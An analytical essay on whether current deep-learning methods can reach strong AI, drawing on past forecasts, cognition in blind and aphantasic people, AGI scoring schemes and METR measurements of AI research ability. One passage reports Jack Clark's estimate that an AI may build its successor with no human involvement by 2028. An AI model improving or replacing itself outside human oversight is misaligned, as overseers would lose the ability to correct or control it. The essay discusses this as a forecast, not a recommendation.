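That answer also supports the other side. A system trained on an enormous amount of text and images before its first game doesn't start from scratch either, and this training seems to work. On most levels of ARC-AGI-3, whose games are new to both the model and people, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. A system that takes instructions in words can also receive a new goal without retraining. The Frostbite gap was real, but it applied to networks that began each game with random weights, and leading systems no longer start that way.

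Needing more data than a child does not count much against a system as strong AI, because the data used before it goes into service are mainly an expense. Developers pay once, and every copy of the network benefits. A human who needed 500 years of medical school would never get to practise, but a program that simulated those years in a month might be an excellent doctor.

Strong AI has to match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, including learning a new task quickly. A new employee, for example, learns a company's odd filing system from the few examples that exist. Data are also scarce for robots, because each hour of practice adds wear to a real machine unless a simulation can replace it.

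### Predictions about what would fail

If the method premise is a forecast, the record of similar forecasts is relevant. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a panel of prominent AI researchers who mostly agreed that strong AI was very far off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that scores on Winograd schemas, then between 50 and 60%, would not reach 80 or 90%.

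The schema forecast was correct, since its two years ended around the start of 2019 and models did not reach 90% until that November. But they reached it within months of the deadline, so it would have been wrong to take the forecast as a sign of a deep obstacle.

Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether an invention is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. To know that strong AI is decades off, a critic would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find. The argument applies to Constantin, who wrote that she didn't know what concepts were. But it also counts against short forecasts, and famous misjudgements such as Wright's are not a random sample of predictions.

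A bet on image generators tested a claim much like hers. In June 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls predicting that such errors would soon go away. A reader called Vitor replied that they came from the lack of an internal world model, and that fully solving them might require solving AI as a whole. They bet $100 on five prompts. One was for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could draw three of the five correctly at least once in ten attempts.

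The best models drew none of the five pictures correctly in June 2022, one that September and two in January 2024. In June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five on the first try, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, accepted that Alexander had won. Surge AI, whose staff had judged the earlier pictures, described Alexander's position as a bet that bigger but not fundamentally different models would fix the errors. The result only partly supports this, because a new design helped as well as more computing. According to OpenAI, the 4o generator is part of a language model and works differently from DALL-E 2, which started with random noise and gradually removed it.

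In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that image generators had mastered composition. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. When he asked the same model for a scene that included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row. But it correctly drew another new scene he asked for, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, so memorised prompts can't explain all of its success. The model also failed on a harder prompt of Alexander's, with a fox, a raven and a newspaper.

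Sceptics have been more accurate about robots and cars. Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also lists twenty predictions by car and technology executives, mostly about self-driving cars. By his reckoning, none of the eighteen that had fallen due had come true.

Here are some of the forecasts side by side:

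| Who and when | What would not happen | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel member, about 2017 | 80% on Winograd schemas within two years | Held, then overtaken within a year |
| Panel member, about 2017 | A robot that unloads a dishwasher without breakages within two years | Apparently held |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Likely to hold |
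| Brooks, 2018 | A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within its area of a major US city before 2032 | Disputed |
| Brooks, 2018 | A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house before 2025 | Held |
| Brooks, 2018 | A laboratory robot that gets around an ordinary cluttered home, steps included, before 2026 | Held |
| LeCun, 2022 | A text-only model that knows an object moves with the table under it | Failed within about a year |
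| Vitor, 2022 | Three of five complex pictures drawn correctly by June 2025 | Failed |
| Marcus, 2025 | Simple scenes that image generators get wrong becoming hard to find by the end of 2027 | Open |

The taxi prediction is less clear than the rest. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, Brooks declared the 50-city prediction safe ahead of its deadline. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year and couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027. By 2 September it was in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo would still have to more than triple that number in 16 months to reach 50, so Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

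He had also written that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States, and that Tesla's taxis all had people in them or following behind. RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) lists six cities where Tesla offers driverless rides.

Whether the disputed prediction holds depends on what "driverless" means. Brooks admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks like what he expected in 2032 at the earliest, but says it doesn't count because people help the cars remotely. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to about 7,000 dark traffic lights. They asked for human confirmation at so many that requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. This is good evidence that the cars lacked something any driver has, but they still carry passengers around a city with nobody at the wheel.

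### Does the choice of cases bias the table?

Selective attention probably skews the record of predictions about AI, in more than one direction. A confident "never" that fails within a year gets more attention than a robot that still can't deliver parcels. The wording also matters, because Brooks mostly predicted that something would not happen before a certain year, which is much safer than saying that a method can never do it.

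A table of sceptics' predictions also leaves out the optimists' failures. Open Philanthropy (2016) recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took about forty years. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of about 13 to 30.

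A larger sample is fairer than a list of anecdotes. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted each other. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation in 121 years, while others who were asked about every task said 44 years. Most of that difference must come from the wording, which is a further problem with surveys.

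Even a fair sample of failed predictions would need careful interpretation because, as Yudkowsky points out, the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When a program beat the world chess champion, we learned something about the progress of AI, but also that chess needs less general intelligence than people had supposed. Image generators may have succeeded on the five prompts partly because those prompts, too, needed less general intelligence than people had supposed.

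The forecasts in the table that failed concern text and pictures, where data are plentiful and a new model can reach everyone in a day. Those that held mostly concern machines that have to touch things. Selection alone seems unlikely to explain this pattern. The forecasts that held support a premise about robots much better than one about strong AI in general, since motors, batteries and safety rules slow robots down no matter how good their networks are.

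### What counts as a present method

Whether the method premise has already failed depends partly on what counts as deep learning. Brooks predicted in 2018 that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he marks the prediction correct because of language models. But language models are deep networks trained by gradient descent, and most people would call them deep learning's greatest success.

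Under the definition used here, reinforcement learning on top of a language model is a present method. So is a world model like V-JEPA, a large network trained by gradient descent on video. Using a world model to plan a robot's actions would be a further step, but the parts needed for it already exist. The changes since 2017 also look like minor advances by Constantin's standard. The most important one is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published later that year. It belongs with convolutional networks, her example of a minor advance, more than with backpropagation.

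Neither side can be proved wrong if critics call every successful addition a breakthrough and optimists call every addition a small change. The fairest remedy is to fix the list of methods on the day someone makes the claim. Even then, "world model" is hard to list because its meaning is unclear. Brooks complains that people use the term for whatever suits them, and finds it absurd to spend millions learning a world model from video games whose code already contains one.

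The best-known critics now make fairly specific claims. LeCun, who repeated his call for a new approach in April 2026, argues against language models, but his own alternative still relies on deep networks. Marcus goes further and attributes the failures he finds to limitations inherent in language models. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

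Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects fast progress. He wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". The essay called for slowing the pace. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that his co-founder Jack Clark saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI will build its successor without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Neither is a neutral judge, because their company sells such models.

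Both forecasts could be right even if the method premise is true. Constantin may be right that a discovery is missing, but she assumed that people would have to make it. If AI systems become good enough at research to make it themselves, strong AI could arrive soon even if scaling alone would never produce it.

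## Whether strong AI needs these abilities

If an AI system discovers how to give machines a missing ability, it will have to do that research without the ability, so it matters how much a mind can do without it. The human evidence comes from people who have never seen, people who can't form mental images, and patients who lost the drive to act after brain injuries. Even one such person who reasons normally shows that a mind can be generally intelligent without the missing ability. But that person can still rely on the rest of a human brain, and a machine may have no equivalent.

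### People who have never seen

People blind from birth reason as well as anyone else, so general intelligence can't require sight. They also understand space. According to the review *Spatial Competence and Brain Plasticity in Congenital Blindness via Sensory Substitution Devices*, they can avoid obstacles, remember where things are, keep track of their position as they walk and form mental maps. By touch, they learn the layout of the space in front of them as efficiently as sighted people. On some spatial tasks they do better than blindfolded sighted people, and some find their way by listening to echoes.

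Blindness does make some spatial tasks harder. *Missing images*, which cites an analysis of 31 studies, reports no general deficit in navigation but says that learning a new space seems to take longer. In eight of the 11 spatial imagery studies covered by the review *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind*, blind participants did about as well as sighted ones or better, though in one of the eight they struggled to imagine concealed objects. *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability* found that, after feeling a solid shape, people blind since early life were worse at picking out the outline that a cut through it would produce.

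These results count against the necessity premise for vision, but not for spatial understanding, which blind people acquire by other means. *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps* reports that people blind from an early age tend to rely on words or on the feel of their own movements, whereas sighted people picture the scene. A language model has words but no experience of moving through space, so we can't infer from the human cases whether words alone would be enough. Still, a poor score on a test like BabyVision isn't enough reason to deny that a system is generally intelligent, since a blind mathematician couldn't answer the questions either.

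### Rotating shapes without picturing them

Some sighted people can't call up mental images, a condition called aphantasia. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a man, MX, who suddenly found he could no longer picture his wife's face. His language and memory were normal and his intelligence was well above average. The researchers gave him a standard test in which people compare two drawn objects that face different ways. Most people take longer as the angle between the objects increases, as if they were turning one of them in their minds. MX's times rose up to 40 degrees and then hardly changed until 160 degrees. He was slower overall than the ten people he was compared with, but just as accurate, and he said he had been comparing the angles between the objects.

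Larger studies have found the same. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that people with the condition are at least as accurate as others at mental rotation, although they take longer. They do worse at imagining future events, which they describe in less detail.

These people may have mental images without being aware of them. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* discusses this possibility and cites a study in which people with aphantasia correctly judged, for example, whether a beaver is longer than a fox, but usually more slowly than others. MX's times are hard to explain this way, because rotating an image unconsciously should also take longer for larger angles.

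If MX really used no mental images, a task that seems to need a certain mental process may not need it. A critic who says that a machine must simulate a scene internally to reason about it would therefore have to show that no other method works. But another method may work only on some tasks. For example, comparing angles works for two drawings side by side but doesn't help in working out what someone across the table can see.

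### A man who did nothing unless asked

The human cases closest to a chatbot are patients with auto-activation deficit, also called loss of psychic self-activation. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports that they tend to stay in the same place all day without speaking or starting anything. They act when someone prompts them, but the effect is partial and soon wears off.

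*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes one such patient, who was followed for three years. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, had damage deep in both halves of his brain after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. Left alone, he neither talked nor began any activity. When doctors questioned him, he said his mind was completely empty. Yet fifteen months after the injury he scored 99 on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, where the average is 100.

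Much of LD's intellect had suffered along with his drive, so he isn't a clear example of intellect without drive. On the same occasion he could think of only 3 words in a test where healthy people manage about 16, and after a delay he recalled 5 words from a list, against a normal 14. He also had great trouble explaining the rule he had used to sort some cards. By the end of the third year, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75%. He chose films to watch, went shopping and had dreams again. But his memory and planning had barely improved, and he still depended on other people for anything complicated.

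Riveros and colleagues cite cleaner evidence from earlier work on other patients. One had damage to the lower part of the pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, and lost his drive but didn't have LD's problems with planning and mental control. Another, with damage to the upper part, had those problems but kept his drive. There are very few such patients, but they suggest that drive depends on partly different circuits from planning and mental control.

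A person can also want to do something without being able to start it. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but can't get themselves to begin.

So an adult can keep a good deal of intelligence after losing initiative. We can't conclude that LD could have developed his intelligence without initiative, because he had spent 26 years wanting things and learning from the results. Language models are better evidence on that point, because they acquired their knowledge from training that people arranged. A machine also needs much less help to get started than LD did. A few lines of software can prompt a model every second for a year, which is how the agents with no task kept going, but those lines can't supply a good choice of what to do next.

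We can't learn much from these people about whether strong AI needs intuitive physics or common sense. As far as the studies show, they all still knew that cups fall and that walls are solid, so their reasoning may have relied on that knowledge.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to give computers "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade.

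The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had to see, move and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants. Our brains therefore became very good at these skills, and we use them without noticing the work involved. Algebra is only a few thousand years old, and we find it hard because our brains did not evolve for it, not because it requires especially large amounts of computation.

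This explains well why people misjudge which tasks are hard. It is a less reliable guide to what machines will learn next, because training doesn't repeat evolution. Language evolved recently, yet programmers struggled with it for as long as with vision. Deep learning then did well at language, and at naming objects in photographs, largely because the internet is full of text and captioned pictures. Robots may be clumsy as much because they lack training data as because human motor skills are so old.

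*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that models did worse than most people on Raven's matrices, the test on which LD scored normally, when they had to look at the patterns. When the same problems were described in writing, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models apparently had trouble perceiving the patterns, not reasoning about them, which makes the paradox more specific.

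None of this shows that perception is necessary for reasoning. Children can see and grasp objects long before they can do algebra, but machines gained these abilities in nearly the opposite order.

### Can a very uneven system be general?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people may look back on it as the model with which AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Whether that is reasonable depends on how one combines the model's uneven abilities into an overall judgment.

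*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty colleagues, including the critic Gary Marcus, gives ten abilities equal weight. A score of 100% would mean AGI. The paper scored two models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
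| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The abilities that critics of deep learning care about count for little here. Common sense is worth 2 points, and both models got them. Mental rotation and similar puzzles are worth 2 points, and GPT-5 got none of them. Intuitive physics is tested mainly by spotting impossible events in a video, one of several tasks that share 4 points for visual perception. A system could fail all of those tasks and still score at least 92%. A person blind from birth would lose the 10 points for visual processing and 4 more for visual working memory, and could score no higher than 86%. We don't doubt that blind people have general intelligence, so a score of 100% can't be necessary for it.

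*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that the total also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. In an example from the definition's designers, a system with a total of 90% that could store no new memories would have a kind of amnesia, and would be much less useful than its score suggests. They therefore recommend reporting the separate scores as well. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would overcorrect, because GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its total zero, however good its mathematics.

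The tests may also mean something different for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychologists have validated such tests only on people. A person who can repeat a long story after a day has probably remembered it, while a program may have kept the text in a file.

Google DeepMind published a similar list in March 2026 but did not combine the scores. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults on each of ten faculties, using private tests. They count only what a system can do, not how it does it, and let it use its built-in tools. They suggest a modest version of the necessity premise, that a system with a marked weakness in one faculty will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is plausible, but it leaves open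 which tasks. They also think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines at all.

In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In an article with Hiscott, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, put the chance that a company releases a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He said in a later note on the article that newer models had made him more confident. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first models trained to reason at length. They were right to expect rapid progress on spatial puzzles like MindCube. But intuitive physics is worth so few points that the forecast could come true without any progress on it.

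A system with a serious gap in its abilities isn't strong AI in the sense used here, but it could still change the world. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd denies that the models of early 2026 were AGI, but he notes that an AI could be superb at scientific research and transform society even if it couldn't do most other jobs.

### If AI systems do the research

For people who expect fast progress, AI research is the job that matters most. They can accept that strong AI needs intuitive physics, common sense and everything else on the critics' list, and still expect it soon:

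1. Research on AI consists largely of reading, mathematics, programming and running experiments on computers.
2. Systems may become good enough at this while they still can't keep track of a hidden ball.
3. They could then find out how to build systems that can.

If this is right, strong AI must have the missing abilities, but AI systems could help develop it before they have them. Todd estimates a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, and says this could lead to fully general AI soon afterwards.

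The most-cited evidence for the second step comes from METR. Its researchers find out how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the tasks to a model. The model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
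| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time closer to four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach a full working month by about May 2027.

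There are several reasons not to rely on that date. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and the first four figures in the table predate the correction. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows whether the trend has continued since the spring. And a 50% success rate is low for work that nobody checks. If a model with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to go wrong in each hour, it will finish a five-hour task about 80% of the time, but a 40-hour task only about 18% of the time.

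AI companies publish figures about their own research that outsiders can't check. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

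These shares don't measure how much faster the research is going, and in September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its own pace. Even automating all the programming might not double the pace. If programming takes up 40% of a research project and AI reduces that time to nothing, the project still takes 60% as long, so it goes only about 1.7 times as fast. To go much faster, AI systems would also have to take over the remaining work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

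Some evidence suggests that they struggle with this remaining work. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Opus 4.8 is no longer among the best models.

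### What unsupervised work requires

Sceptics can answer that long, unsupervised work requires the disputed abilities. Todd, who isn't a sceptic, writes that the models of early 2026 were worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Whoever manages that job has to remember what the contractor promised last week, know that plaster must dry before anyone paints it, and notice a problem that nobody has mentioned. The models were also poor at running a vending machine while customers tried to cheat them, at learning from long experience and at judging how sure they were of something.

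Research in a laboratory or on robots also needs these abilities, but AI research is a partial exception because so much of it happens inside a computer. A system trying to improve how well a video model tracks hidden objects doesn't need to be able to track them itself. It can write a new training method, run it and check the score on a test such as IntPhys 2. The sceptics' answer is therefore weak where the missing ability is intuitive physics, because tests for it already exist and a program can score them.

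The case that strong AI needs these abilities is stronger for memory, judgement and initiative. In research, somebody has to notice when a rising score comes from a flaw in the test, as it partly did with V-JEPA's "surprise", or abandon an idea after three months because a better one has turned up. No benchmark can reliably score such decisions within an afternoon, so a system can't improve at them just by trying thousands of variations. If AI systems need people to make these decisions, research will go only as fast as those people can make them.
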